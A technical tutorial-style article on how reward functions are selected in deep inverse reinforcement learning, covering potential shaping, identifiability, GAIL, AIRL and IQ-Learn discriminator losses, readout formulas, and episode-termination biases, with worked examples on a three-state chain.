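# How architecture, regularization and optimization choose the reward in deep inverse reinforcement learning

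## Why behaviour leaves many rewards possible

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring an agent's reward function from its behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer supplies the reward function, which assigns a number to every step the agent might take, and an algorithm searches for the behaviour that maximizes the total. Supplying the reward is often the harder part. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, 2024) observes that most research relies on benchmarks with a ready-made reward, while in a real application the choice of reward can decide whether the project succeeds. Recordings of a skilled driver are easier to get than a formula for good driving, and a reward inferred from them could in principle guide a machine through situations the driver never met.

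Many reward functions explain the same behaviour equally well. We call these the consistent rewards. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) stress in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that this ambiguity remains even for an observer who knows the expert's behaviour perfectly, so more data does not remove it. A method that returns a single reward therefore needs a tie-break, a way to select one of the consistent rewards. In older methods, the tie-break was an explicit rule. When the reward is a neural network, usually nobody writes such a rule, and the choice depends on the network's architecture, the penalties on it, its initial weights and when training stops.

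### The soft-optimal expert

The standard setting is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward r(s, a), a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and dynamics that give the probability of landing in each state s′ after taking action a in state s. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The return of a run is the discounted sum of its rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, and an optimal policy maximizes the expected return. V(s) is the expected return from state s onwards under an optimal policy. Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in s first and acting optimally after that.

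A perfectly optimal expert reveals very little about its reward, because an observer learns only which action has the highest Q-value in each state, not by how much. Cao and colleagues mention the degenerate case of a constant reward, which makes every action optimal and so explains any expert. A reward of 1 for each action the expert takes and 0 for all others also fits, but neither reward helps predict what the expert would do elsewhere.

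Many modern methods therefore assume an expert who is slightly random, in a particular way. In the maximum-entropy or soft-optimal model, the expert maximizes the return plus a bonus of λ times the entropy of the policy, a measure of how random its choices are. The best policy then has the form

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s, a)/λ) / Σ exp(Q(s, a′)/λ),

with the sum running over all actions a′. (V and Q now include the entropy bonus.) Good actions are frequent, bad ones are rare but never absent, and as λ shrinks to zero the expert turns into a perfect optimizer. For the observer the gain is that frequencies now carry magnitudes. If the expert takes action a three times as often as action b, then Q(s, a) exceeds Q(s, b) by λ log 3.

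Maximum-entropy IRL can be read without the odd claim that experts enjoy randomness. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) proves that it is equivalent to dynamic discrete choice, a model econometricians were already using. In that model, the agent always takes the best action, but its payoffs include a random shock that only the agent can see. With the right distribution of shocks, the same reward produces the same policy in both models, so no record of states and actions can tell them apart.

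### Potential shaping

Frequencies compare actions within one state. They carry no information about how much of an action's appeal comes from the reward it earns at once and how much from the states it leads to. The algebra is short. In the soft model

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)]  and  λ log π(a|s) = Q(s, a) − V(s),

where E averages over the possible next states. Putting the first equation into the second and solving for the reward gives

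r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)].

An observer who knows π, λ, γ and the dynamics still doesn't know V. Cao and colleagues prove that any function of the state can serve as V, and that each choice yields exactly one reward for which the observed policy is soft-optimal. Counting the unknowns gives the same result. With n states and k actions, the reward has n × k entries. The policy supplies only n × (k − 1) independent probabilities, because the probabilities in each state add up to 1. That leaves n free numbers, one for each state.

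Subtracting one consistent reward from another cancels the log π term and leaves γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s) for some function Φ of the state. This is called potential shaping, and it comes from work on adding hints to a reward so that an agent learns faster. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) studied which changes to a reward preserve the optimal policy. They identified positive linear transformations, which are familiar from utility theory, and the addition of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for any potential Φ. Shaping preserves the optimal policy because the added terms telescope. The agent loses on leaving a high-potential state what it gained on entering. Over a whole run that starts in s, the additions sum to −Φ(s), which depends only on where the agent starts and not on what it does afterwards.

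When an expert is perfectly optimal in one known environment, rewards can differ by more than a shaping term and still explain its behaviour, as the constant reward already shows. Ng and colleagues proved a converse, but according to the course notes *Reward Shaping*, it rests on an assumption about the dynamics, which Jenner and colleagues weakened in 2022. In the soft-optimal case, two rewards have the same soft-optimal policy exactly when they differ by a shaping term. Kang states this equivalence and credits the econometricians Magnac and Thesmar (2002) with the original version.

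*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) extends this from finite tables to general state and action spaces, including the continuous ones used in robotics, over a fixed number of steps. Adding a function h to the reward then leaves the distribution of trajectories unchanged if and only if h is the sum of a shaping term and a function that is zero on everything the soft-optimal policy visits with positive probability. The second function is an additional freedom, which allows arbitrary changes to the reward on events that have probability zero.

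### Three states in a row

A reward can be consistent with an agent's behaviour and still look misleading. In a small example, an agent moves through three states, s1, s2 and s3, with a discount factor of 0.9. It can choose "stay" or "forward" in s1 and s2, but s3 is absorbing, so the agent never leaves it. The original reward is 1 for entering s3 and 0 otherwise. Shaping with Φ(s2) = 5 and Φ = 0 in the other two states changes the reward to 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 for moving from s1 to s2, 1 − 5 = −4 for moving from s2 to s3, and 0.9 × 5 − 5 = −0.5 for staying in s2. The last column of the table uses a different potential, with Φ(s1) = 0.9, Φ(s2) = 1 and Φ(s3) = 0.

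| Step | Original reward | Shaped, Φ(s2) = 5 | Shaped, Φ(s1) = 0.9, Φ(s2) = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| stay in s1 | 0 | 0 | −0.09 |
| s1 → s2 | 0 | 4.5 | 0 |
| stay in s2 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| s2 → s3 | 1 | −4 | 0 |
| remain in s3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The rewards in the middle column lead to the same behaviour as the original ones, although an auditor who read only that column would conclude that the agent is trying to reach s2 and that reaching the goal is a punishment. The forward path has a return of 4.5 + 0.9 × (−4) = 0.9, which equals the original return of 0 + 0.9 × 1. The agent still leaves s2, because leaving gives a return of −4 and waiting there for ever gives −0.5/(1 − 0.9) = −5. Every action in s2 is worth exactly 5 less than before, and a shift common to all the actions in a state cancels in the soft-optimal formula, so a slightly random expert would also choose each action as often as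 before.

The last column fits the behaviour too. There, reaching the goal earns nothing and the agent moves on only because waiting costs a little.

It doesn't matter which column is right as long as the environment stays the same. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain why it matters when the dynamics change: a shaping term computed from the old next states is no longer a shaping term for the new ones. Suppose the reward is a table over states and actions, and the two controls in s1 are swapped, so that "forward" keeps the agent in s1 and "stay" takes it to s2. An agent with the original reward learns the new controls and walks to the goal. An agent with the middle column presses "forward" in s1 forever, earning 4.5 a step for a return of 45. The last column also fails, by a smaller margin, because "forward" in s1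 gives a reward of 0 and "stay", which now leads out of s1, gives −0.09.

It matters that the table has no entry for the next state. A network that takes s′ as input and computes γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) from the state the agent actually reaches would still work after the swap, because shaping of that form doesn't change the optimal policy under any dynamics. But the training data contain no case where the agent presses "forward" in s1 and stays put, so they don't constrain the network to follow that formula on the one transition where it is now needed.

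### Constants, scale and unvisited states

Adding a constant c to every reward is a special case of shaping, with Φ = −c/(1 − γ) in all states, so it changes no behaviour. The constant must also be added to the rewards after the agent reaches the goal, but many programs end the episode there and give no further reward. If such a program adds 1 to the reward for each step in s1 and s2, waiting in s2 forever gives a return of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, while moving on to the goal gives 2, so the agent learns to wait.

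Multiplying the reward by a positive number does not change which policies are optimal, so the scale of the reward cannot be recovered from a perfectly optimal expert's behaviour. Doubling the reward does make a soft-optimal expert favour better actions more strongly, so an observer who knows λ can recover the scale. Without λ, the observer can determine only the ratio of the reward to λ from the action frequencies. Cao and colleagues contrast this with the work of Amin and Singh, who observed an expert without the entropy bonus in several suitably chosen environments and still recovered the reward only up to a scaling and a shift.

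The reward can also vary outside the support, which is the set of states and actions that the training data cover. This freedom is small in the theorem of Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, because a soft-optimal policy gives every action some probability, so the only states outside the support are those that no policy can reach from the start. Real data sets, however, hold a limited number of demonstrations, usually by someone good at the task, and will not include an action to which the model gives one chance in a million. The reward for such an action is free in practice, even though it is determined in theory.

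### What a second expert would add

Richer data than usual can remove most of the ambiguity. Cao and colleagues prove that the behaviour of two soft-optimal experts who share a reward but have different discount factors or dynamics determines that reward up to a constant, provided that the two problems differ enough. They differ enough if no pair of non-constant potentials, one for each expert, produces the same shaping term in both problems. Requiring the shaping terms to match gives one equation for each state and action but only two unknowns for each state, so the condition tends to hold when the actions have varied effects. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a condition for identifying the reward that is necessary as well as sufficient.

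In the three-state row, observing an impatient expert's choice in s2 once is enough to tell the two rewards apart. With γ = 0.5 and the original reward, the expert still goes forward from s2, apart from occasional random choices. Under the reward with Φ(s2) = 5, the expert prefers to wait in s2 forever, because waiting has a total penalty of 0.5/(1 − 0.5) = 1, while leaving has a penalty of 4.

A deadline can also help identify the reward. If the reward function stays the same throughout the task and the task stops after a known number of steps, the expert has less future reward to consider as the end approaches. The resulting change in behaviour shows how much of an action's appeal came from future reward. Cao and colleagues show that this can determine the reward up to an additive constant, given enough variety in where the actions lead.

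These results assume that the policies are known exactly. Cao and colleagues warn that when the policies are estimated, a badly conditioned system of equations makes the answer unstable. This means that if two experts differ only slightly, small errors in the estimated frequencies become large errors in the reward. The results also require collecting a second data set, whereas the traditional setup, as Fu and colleagues describe it, has a single environment.

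### Explicit and implicit tie-breaks

Without such data, something else has to select the reward. This tie-break can be explicit, meaning someone states it as a rule, or implicit, meaning it is a by-product of how people build and train the network. Ng and Russell's 2000 algorithm, one of the earliest in the field, uses explicit tie-breaks. Among the rewards that make the expert optimal, it picks the one with the largest margin between the expert's policy and the alternatives, after subtracting a penalty for large rewards. The algorithm needs some limit on size because multiplying the reward by a positive constant keeps a perfectly optimal expert optimal, so the margin could otherwise grow without end.

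Econometricians settled on a different rule, the anchor action. In every state the analyst declares the reward of one action to be known, usually zero. In Rust's study of when to replace bus engines the anchor is replacement, because the cost of a new engine is part of the model's specification and needs no estimating. Kang goes through the reasons why this suffices. With r = 0 at the anchor action, the equations of the soft model reduce to

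V(s) = γE[V(s′)] − λ log π(anchor|s),

where the expectation follows the anchor action. The reward no longer appears in this equation, and it has exactly one solution. V then gives Q for the anchor, the observed frequencies give Q for all other actions, and r follows.

Kang calls the anchor a normalization rather than a restriction because it rules out no preference that behaviour could express. That is fair for the training environment, but using the learned reward in any other environment requires the anchor to be true. In the three-state row, setting "stay" to zero yields the original reward, while setting "forward" to zero yields the last column of the table. These two rewards lead to opposite choices once someone swaps the controls in s1. Still, critics can identify and dispute an explicit rule.

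Implicit tie-breaks, in which a formula favours a reward that nobody deliberately chose, are harder to spot, and some predate deep networks. Many maximum-entropy methods assume that the probability of a whole trajectory grows exponentially with its summed reward. Cao and colleagues point out that this amounts to treating V as a constant, and hence the expert as short-sighted. Setting V = 0 in the reward formula leaves only λ log π(a|s), which is higher for actions the expert takes more often. This is a consistent reward, but it encourages only imitation. Fu and colleagues show that the simplest single-step version of their own method converges to the same function, which they reject because it ties the reward to what was optimal in the training environment.

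### The deep methods, and which freedoms hurt them

These freedoms remain in three families of deep learning methods. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016, trains a discriminator network to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the learner's, and trains the learner to make the two indistinguishable. A readout formula turns the discriminator's output into a reward for the learner, but Fu and colleagues consider the discriminator unsuitable as a reward to keep after training, because at optimality it outputs 0.5 for every state and action.

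Fu and colleagues propose adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) as an alternative. AIRL still trains a discriminator and a learner against each other, but it splits the discriminator's score into a reward part and a shaping part, in the hope that the reward part will keep working when the dynamics change.

A preference reward model is a network that scores behaviour or text and learns from pairs in which a person has marked the better one. It is usually trained under the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring A to B is the logistic function of A's reward minus B's. Adding the same constant to the rewards of all answers to one prompt therefore leaves these probabilities unchanged.

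How much the ambiguity matters depends on how the reward is used. Someone who only wants the policy from the original training can ignore it. If the reward is used to train a new policy in the same environment, shaping can be ignored, because it does not change the optimal policy and, as Fu and colleagues note, may even speed up learning. Shaping becomes harmful when the dynamics change, as they did with the swapped controls.

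Values outside the support cause problems sooner. A new policy begins with roughly random actions, so it reaches states the expert never visited, and the optimizer then steers it towards any high outputs the network happens to produce there. A small error can be enough. Suppose that a network has learned the original reward for both forward moves in the three-state row, but has no data on waiting in s2. If its output for waiting is above 0.1, waiting for ever is worth more than the reward of 1 at the goal, and the new policy stops one step short of the goal, even in the environment where the expert gave the demonstrations.

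## Choosing the discriminator's loss and readout formula

Training a reward network against a learner requires choosing a loss for the discriminator and a readout formula that turns its output into a reward. GAIL has a default for both. Its loss looks like an ordinary classifier's, but it already breaks ties between rewards that explain the demonstrations equally well. Its readout formula can make an agent gain or lose reward simply by prolonging an episode.

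### From a penalty on rewards to a classifier

*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) derives the discriminator from inverse reinforcement learning with a penalty on the reward. It describes a policy π by its visits ρ_π(s, a), the expected discounted number of times that the policy takes action a in state s. The return is then Σ ρ_π(s, a) r(s, a). The visits fully determine the policy, because dividing each state's visits by their total gives back π(a|s).

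Inverse reinforcement learning then means choosing r to maximize

Σ ρ_E r − max over π of [Σ ρ_π r + λH(π)] − ψ(r),

where ρ_E stands for the expert's visits, H(π) is the entropy of the learner's policy and λ is its weight. The first two terms favour rewards under which the expert does better than its best rival. The last term, ψ, is a convex function that assigns a penalty to each reward function. (Ho and Ermon write costs instead of rewards, and their D is the probability of "learner". Here D is the probability of "expert".)

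The expression is concave in the reward, and the learner's side of it is convex in the visits, so the two optimizations can change places without affecting the result. The learner then minimizes

ψ*(ρ_E − ρ_π) − λH(π),  where ψ*(x) = max over r of [Σ x r − ψ(r)].

The convex conjugate of ψ, written ψ*, is the largest lead that any reward can give the expert over the learner, net of that reward's penalty. Each choice of ψ therefore defines a different measure of mismatch between learner and expert. With a constant ψ, some reward can magnify any mismatch without limit, so the learner has to copy the expert's visits exactly. The rewards are then the Lagrange multipliers of the constraints ρ_π = ρ_E, which is why Ho and Ermon call inverse reinforcement learning the dual of matching visits. But exact copying isn't useful in a large environment, because the demonstrations cover a tiny part of it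 and the learner would have to avoid everything else.

GAIL uses the penalty

ψ(r) = Σ ρ_E [r − log(1 − e^(−r))] if r is positive everywhere, and infinity otherwise.

It looks arbitrary until one puts it into the objective. The expert's reward then cancels against the first part of the penalty, which leaves Σ ρ_E log(1 − e^(−r)) − Σ ρ_π r. Writing D for 1 − e^(−r), which lies between 0 and 1 because r is positive, turns this into

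Σ ρ_E log D + Σ ρ_π log(1 − D).

Maximizing this is the same as training a classifier with the logistic loss to separate the expert's steps from the learner's. Solving D = 1 − e^(−r) for the reward gives GAIL's readout formula, r = −log(1 − D), so in the original derivation the loss and the formula are a single choice. The resulting measure of mismatch is, up to a constant, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard distance between probability distributions. Work on imitation still starts from this objective. For example, *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026), which deals with several agents, restates it.

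### What the penalty selects

Potential shaping changes Σ ρ r by the same amount for every policy, so that amount cancels when we subtract the learner's return from the expert's. Two rewards that differ by a shaping term therefore give the same objective value except for the penalty ψ, and the maximization selects the one with the smaller penalty. This tie-break is explicit in the derivation, but someone who only sees a classifier in the code will probably miss it.

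GAIL's penalty on a single expert step, r − log(1 − e^(−r)), is smallest at r = log 2, or about 0.693. *IQ-Learn* (Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2021) instead uses a quadratic penalty, a constant times r², which is smallest at zero. In the three-state row, an expert who always goes forward has discounted visits of 1 for the step from s1 to s2, 0.9 for the step from s2 to s3, and 8.1 for staying in s3. With the constant set to 1, the quadratic penalty is 0.9 for the original reward, 34.65 for the version with Φ(s2) = 5, and 0 for the version in which reaching the goal earns nothing and waiting costs a little, so it selects the last of these.

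GAIL's penalty rules out all three columns because each contains a reward that is zero or negative. Among all shaped versions of the original reward, the penalty is smallest for the last column with 0.693 added to every entry. So both penalties lead to the reward that failed once someone swapped the controls in s1. They average only over the expert's visits, and in this row shaping can make the reward constant along the expert's path.

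Garg and colleagues prove that a strongly convex penalty on the reward, one that curves upwards at least as fast as some quadratic, makes the reward at the solution unique. Their method trains one network for Q, without a separate discriminator, and computes the reward of a transition as Q(s, a) − γV(s′). They also show that bounding the reward's size leads to the total variation distance between the expert's and the learner's visits, limiting its steepness leads to the Wasserstein-1 distance, and penalizing its square leads to the χ² divergence. The following table gives the reward they derive for six measures of mismatch, with its value at a perfect match and on steps that only the learner takes.

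| Measure of mismatch | Optimal reward | At a perfect match | Where only the learner goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | ρ_E/ρ_π | 1 | 0 |
| Reverse KL | −1 − log(ρ_π/ρ_E) | −1 | no lower limit |
| Squared Hellinger | √(ρ_E/ρ_π) − 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Pearson χ² | 2(1 − ρ_π/ρ_E) | 0 | no lower limit |
| Total variation | ½ sign(1 − ρ_π/ρ_E) | 0 | −0.5 |
| Jensen–Shannon | log ½(1 + ρ_E/ρ_π) | 0 | −0.693 |

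Although these rewards differ a great deal, the imitating policies may not. On LunarLander, a simulated landing task, Garg and colleagues trained from one demonstration with 10 seeds for each measure. Jensen–Shannon, Hellinger and χ² gave similar returns, and KL did worse. The experiment scored only the policy, so it doesn't show which reward is better to keep. They did compare rewards on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, where the learned reward had a correlation of 0.99 with the true one. But adding a constant to the reward or rescaling it doesn't change the correlation, and the comparison did not involve new dynamics. Garg and colleagues list as a limitation that the recovered reward depends on the environment's dynamics, which prevents simple transfer.

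Their quadratic penalty has a weakness of its own. The χ² reward in the table has no lower limit on steps the expert never takes, and a penalty averaged over expert data does nothing to restrain it there. Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues (2023), in *LS-IQ*, point out that this penalty caused instability with continuous actions, and that the IQ-Learn code in practice penalized the reward on the learner's steps as well. They analyse that version. With equal weight on both kinds of step and a penalty constant c, the optimal reward is

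r = (1/c) × (ρ_E − ρ_π)/(ρ_E + ρ_π),

which always lies between −1/c and 1/c and is zero at a match. Training amounts to regressing the reward towards 1/c on the expert's steps and −1/c on the learner's. This closes the freedom of scale, but whoever sets c chooses the scale, and the demonstrations have no say in it. Penalties of this kind remain in use: *RIZE* (2025), a later method with an adaptive regularizer, sets out from the same objective and from IQ-Learn's quadratic term.

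### The assumed kind of randomness

The entropy term H(π) also affects the reward, because it determines which rewards count as consistent at all. Jeon, Su and colleagues (2020), in *Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replace it with a general convex function of the policy and derive a reward that explains the expert under each choice. With the usual Shannon entropy and λ = 1, their formula gives log π(a|s). With Tsallis entropy, a different measure of randomness, and its two constants set to q = 2 and k = 1, it gives

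2π(a|s) − 1 − Σ π(a′|s)².

Suppose an expert chooses action a with probability 0.75 and action b with probability 0.25. The first formula gives rewards of −0.29 and −1.39, a difference of log 3, or 1.10. The second gives −0.125 and −1.125, a difference of 1. The two differences are close here, but with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 they are 4.60 and 1.96. For an action the expert never takes, the first formula goes to minus infinity, while the second stays finite. If one action looks much worse than another under a learned reward, the gap may therefore be a consequence of the entropy the programmer picked.

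Jeon and colleagues show that any such regularizer rules out the degenerate solution in which a constant reward explains every expert. It does not remove the ambiguity from shaping, since they also prove that adding a shaping term to their solution gives another solution. They acknowledge that they have not proved these are the only solutions.

### What is left when training succeeds

For a fixed learner, the best discriminator under the logistic loss is

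D(s, a) = ρ_E(s, a)/(ρ_E(s, a) + ρ_π(s, a)).

The discriminator's output D tends to 1 on steps that only the expert takes and to 0 on steps that only the learner takes. If training succeeds and the learner takes each step as often as the expert does, D is 1/2 on every step that the two take, so any readout formula gives all of them the same reward. A new policy trained on this constant reward gets no information about which of those steps were better.

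The entropy bonus preserves a small part of the reward. With a positive λ, the learner ends up slightly more random than the expert, and D departs from 1/2 by just enough to offset the bonus. If λ = 0.001 and the learner takes one action three times as often as another, their Q-values differ by only 0.0011. Ho and Ermon tried this weight and one larger positive weight, but only on Reacher, a simulated arm. They set λ to zero on the other eight control tasks, so none of the reward would have remained if the learner had matched the expert perfectly.

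In states that neither the expert nor the learner visits, ρ_E and ρ_π are both zero, so the loss has no term for those states and D can take any value there. Its output depends on the network's architecture, its initial weights and what it retained from earlier in training, when the learner still visited those states. These unconstrained outputs are the first to guide a newly initialized policy.

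Real runs don't reach the ideal point, because demonstrations are finite and a learner in a continuous space almost never repeats a recorded step exactly. An unconstrained discriminator could therefore output 1 on every demonstrated step and 0 on every learner step, however good the imitation. A useful signal depends on the network treating similar steps alike, which the loss does not specify.

A replay buffer, which stores the learner's old steps for reuse, also changes the target. In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) train the discriminator to separate the expert from the whole buffer, a mixture of all the policies so far. They omit the correction that would restore the comparison with the current learner, and find that the method works well without it. Under the formula above, such a discriminator would stay below 1/2 on mistakes the learner has long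 stopped making, as long as they remain in the buffer. An auditor could probably find more in it than in GAIL's original discriminator, but some of that would reflect the mistakes of that particular run.

### Three readout formulas

When a discriminator is trained with the logistic loss, the reward does not have to be GAIL's −log(1 − D), because any increasing function of D gives a higher reward to steps that look more like the expert's. People also use log D and the logit, log D − log(1 − D), which is the sum of the other two formulas and is the discriminator's output before conversion to a probability. The table shows the reward for one step at three values of D, and the undiscounted total reward for a short and a long episode in which D is always 1/2.

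| Readout formula | D = 0.01 | D = 1/2 | D = 0.99 | 10 steps at 1/2 | 100 steps at 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | 0.01 | 0.693 | 4.61 | 6.93 | 69.3 |
| log D | −4.61 | −0.693 | −0.01 | −6.93 | −69.3 |
| log D − log(1 − D) | −4.60 | 0 | 4.60 | 0 | 0 |

All three formulas rank single steps in the same order, but not whole episodes. When the discriminator finds no difference between expert and learner, D = 1/2. With −log(1 − D), a 100-step episode then gets ten times the reward of a 10-step one, and with log D it gets ten times the penalty. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls the first effect survival bias and the second termination bias.

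The cause is a constant added to the reward at every step when no reward follows the end of an episode. −log(1 − D) is 0.693 higher everywhere than the Jensen–Shannon reward in the earlier table, and in a task that never ends the two are equally good. Ho and Ermon's derivation assumes such a task, but most programs don't implement one.

Kostrikov and colleagues show that the bias can give a detour a higher return than the expert's route, even when the discriminator is well trained. In their example, the expert goes from state s1 to s2 and then to a goal, where the episode ends. A learner goes from s1 to s2, back to s1, to s2 again and then to the goal. Half of the expert's steps and half of the learner's go from s1 to s2, so D is 1/2 there. The step to the goal makes up half of the expert's steps but a quarter of the learner's, so D is 2/3. The step back has D = 0. With −log(1 − D), the rewards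 are 0.693, 1.099 and 0. (Kostrikov and colleagues print the first two as 0.3 and 0.477 because they use base-10 logarithms.) With γ = 0.99, the expert's route has a return of 1.78 and the detour has 2.44, because the step back carries no penalty and lets the learner collect the reward for the first step twice. With these rewards, the direct route has the higher return only if γ is below about 0.73.

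Their 2018 experiments showed the bias in both directions. On Hopper, where an episode ends when the robot falls, they replaced the discriminator with a constant D = 1/2 and used −log(1 − D) as the reward. The agent then received 0.693 for each step it stayed up, and no information from the demonstrations. It reached an episode reward of around 1000, about a third of the expert's, and did better than behavioural cloning, which trains a policy to copy the expert's actions directly. A good score on Hopper with this formula is therefore weak evidence that the discriminator has learned anything.

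The opposite case used a simulated Kuka robot arm at a table with three blocks. The arm had to reach a given block in as few frames as possible, or push one block next to another. People recorded demonstrations by controlling the arm through a virtual-reality headset. With −log(1 − D) and no reward after the end of an episode, the agent failed completely, even with 600 demonstrations. Discriminator-Actor-Critic learned the tasks quickly. According to its pseudocode, it uses the logit and also learns a reward for what follows the end of an episode, so this comparison doesn't separate the effects of the two changes.

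The 2020 paper on neutral rewards argues for real-valued formulas such as the logit. In its experiments, on tasks with one and with several ways for an episode to end, changing the formula was enough for the agent to imitate the expert. Kostrikov and colleagues argue that such formulas are still biased. The logit is zero at D = 1/2, but early in training the discriminator easily tells the learner from the expert. If D is 0.1 on the learner's steps, each step has a reward of −2.2, and the agent can learn to end the episode quickly before it learns anything else. The two positions are compatible if "neutral" means unbiased once the learner matches the expert and D is 1/2. The early bias still matters because it prevents some agents from reaching that point.

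### Rewards after the end

Kostrikov and colleagues remove the cause instead of looking for a better formula. When an episode ends, they add an absorbing state, like s3 in the three-state row, to the recordings of both expert and learner. An extra input to the discriminator is 1 in this state and 0 elsewhere, and all other inputs are 0 in it. The discriminator can then learn a reward r_a for being finished, and the last real step has the value

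r(s_T, a_T) + γr_a/(1 − γ).

With D = 1/2 everywhere, an agent now receives 0.693 at every step for ever, whether it finishes after 10 steps or 100, so the constant no longer favours short or long episodes. In the detour example, the expert reaches the absorbing state two steps sooner. If D is also 1/2 there, those two steps add 1.35 to the expert's discounted return, which outweighs the detour's lead of 0.66. The repair also works when an episode ends in failure. If the learner falls and the expert never does, D in the absorbing state drops towards 0, which makes falling as unattractive as the demonstrations imply.

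They ran AIRL's discriminator, with the logit as the reward, both with and without a learned reward for the absorbing state. They conclude that the logit also needs this repair, because without it agents end episodes early to escape negative rewards.

Methods without a separate discriminator have the same problem. IQ-Learn sets the value of everything after the end of an episode to zero. Al-Hafez and colleagues demonstrate the effect with a task in which a point has to reach a green area in the middle of a square, and entering a red area ends the episode. The expert never enters the red area. The IQ-Learn agent did not reach the goal consistently because ending the episode in the red area was not penalized enough. With a proper value for the absorbing state, the agent solved the task. On larger simulated robots, one variant of IQ-Learn did badly on Atlas, Walker and Hopper, where falling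 ends the episode. Al-Hafez and colleagues suspect that the same bias caused the poor results on Walker and Hopper.

*Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) notes that this repair turns a task with an end into one without, and that each environment needs a wrapper to supply the additional states. The programmer also has to distinguish a real ending from a recording that stops early, since the pseudocode of Discriminator-Actor-Critic adds the absorbing state only after a real ending. Kostrikov and colleagues found that computing the value of the absorbing state directly from the formula above was much less stable than learning it step by step. Al-Hafez and colleagues do use the closed form, but their rewards have fixed targets and they clip the Q-values to the range those targets allow.

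### Matching the formula to the task

The reward −log(1 − D) follows from GAIL's own penalty and suits tasks in which ending early means failure, such as walking without falling. If it is the wrong choice, the agent's episodes become longer than the expert's. The agent circles near the goal or moves in tiny steps, and its learned return keeps rising while the task remains unfinished.

log D suits tasks that the agent should finish quickly, because it is negative at every step. It also varies sharply across steps that the expert would never take, where −log(1 − D) is almost flat. When log D is wrong for the task, episodes become shorter than the demonstrations and end in failure. A walking agent, for example, accumulates less penalty by falling early than by continuing to walk.

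The logit is the sensible default for someone who does not know in advance whether long episodes are good. Its typical failure is a run of very short episodes early in training, from which the agent may not recover. Absorbing states are worth adding whenever the agent's behaviour affects when an episode ends. Adding them may also change which formula performs best, as it did in a large 2021 comparison of adversarial imitation methods.

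These effects do not show up in benchmarks with fixed-length episodes. Al-Hafez and colleagues mention that the simulated robots Ant and HalfCheetah almost always run for a set number of steps, so a constant added to the reward gives every policy the same total. A formula chosen on HalfCheetah has therefore not been tested for survival bias. A stored discriminator also does not fully specify a reward unless the readout formula and the treatment of episode endings are stored with it, because the same network can make an agent prolong episodes or end them quickly depending on both.

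The constant discriminator from the Hopper experiment is an easy control to run on any new task. If a policy trained with D fixed at 1/2 already does well, the readout formula and the rules for ending an episode account for much of the success, and the learned reward's contribution is still unknown.

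## Choosing what the reward network sees and how it is built

When GAIL's training succeeds, its discriminator ends at D = 1/2 on every step and no longer separates good actions from bad ones. AIRL preserves this distinction by including the learner's policy in the discriminator. Whether the distinction is useful in another environment depends on the reward network's inputs.

### A single network for reward and shaping

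In AIRL's simplest form, a network gives each state and action a number f(s, a), and the discriminator is

D(s, a) = exp f(s, a) / (exp f(s, a) + π(a|s)).

Here π is the learner's current policy. The program inserts the policy's own value of π(a|s) into the discriminator, so training the discriminator adjusts only f. The logit is f(s, a) − log π(a|s), and AIRL uses it as the learner's reward. Since −log π averages to the entropy of the policy, the learner solves the soft-optimal problem with reward f and λ = 1.

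For a fixed learner, the best discriminator is ρ_E/(ρ_E + ρ_π), as in GAIL. Setting this equal to the formula above gives exp f = π × ρ_E/ρ_π. Visits to a state and action are visits to the state times the probability of the action, so π cancels and

f(s, a) = log π_E(a|s) + log [d_E(s)/d_π(s)],

where π_E is the expert's policy, and d_E and d_π count the visits of expert and learner to the state. Once the learner matches the expert, the last term is zero and f equals log π_E.

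Suppose the expert in the three-state row goes forward with probability 0.9 in both s1 and s2. Then f converges to log 0.9 = −0.105 for going forward and log 0.1 = −2.303 for staying, whatever the expert's goal was. If the two controls in s1 are swapped, as in the earlier example, pressing "forward" keeps the agent in s1. With a discount factor of 0.9, pressing "forward" forever has a return of −0.105/(1 − 0.9) = −1.05, while pressing "stay" and then going on to the goal has a return of −2.303 + 0.9 × (−0.105) = −2.40. The new agent therefore keeps pressing "forward", as the expert did, and never leaves s1.

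*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) proves that this reward still ranks all policies correctly in the training environment. The expert must be somewhat random, because an action it never takes would need f = −∞. *Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning (AIRL)*, a documentation page for the software library imitation, which implements the method, accordingly lists a stochastic expert as a requirement.

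### Separating the shaping from the reward

The full version of AIRL splits f into two networks:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

The last two terms have the form of potential shaping, with h as the potential. Fu and colleagues let g take the action as input too, but they recommend the state-only form on the basis of their theory.

The reason for the split is that it matches the structure of log π_E. If each action has exactly one outcome and the true reward r depends only on the state, the soft model gives

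log π_E(a|s) = Q(s, a) − V(s) = r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s).

So g = r and h = V fit perfectly. A state-only g gives the same output for every action in a state, so the expert's preference among actions has to be represented entirely by γh(s′). This requires h to learn how much better one next state is than another. After training, one keeps g and discards h. If h ends up as V + c, then g is r + (1 − γ)c, so g matches r only up to a constant.

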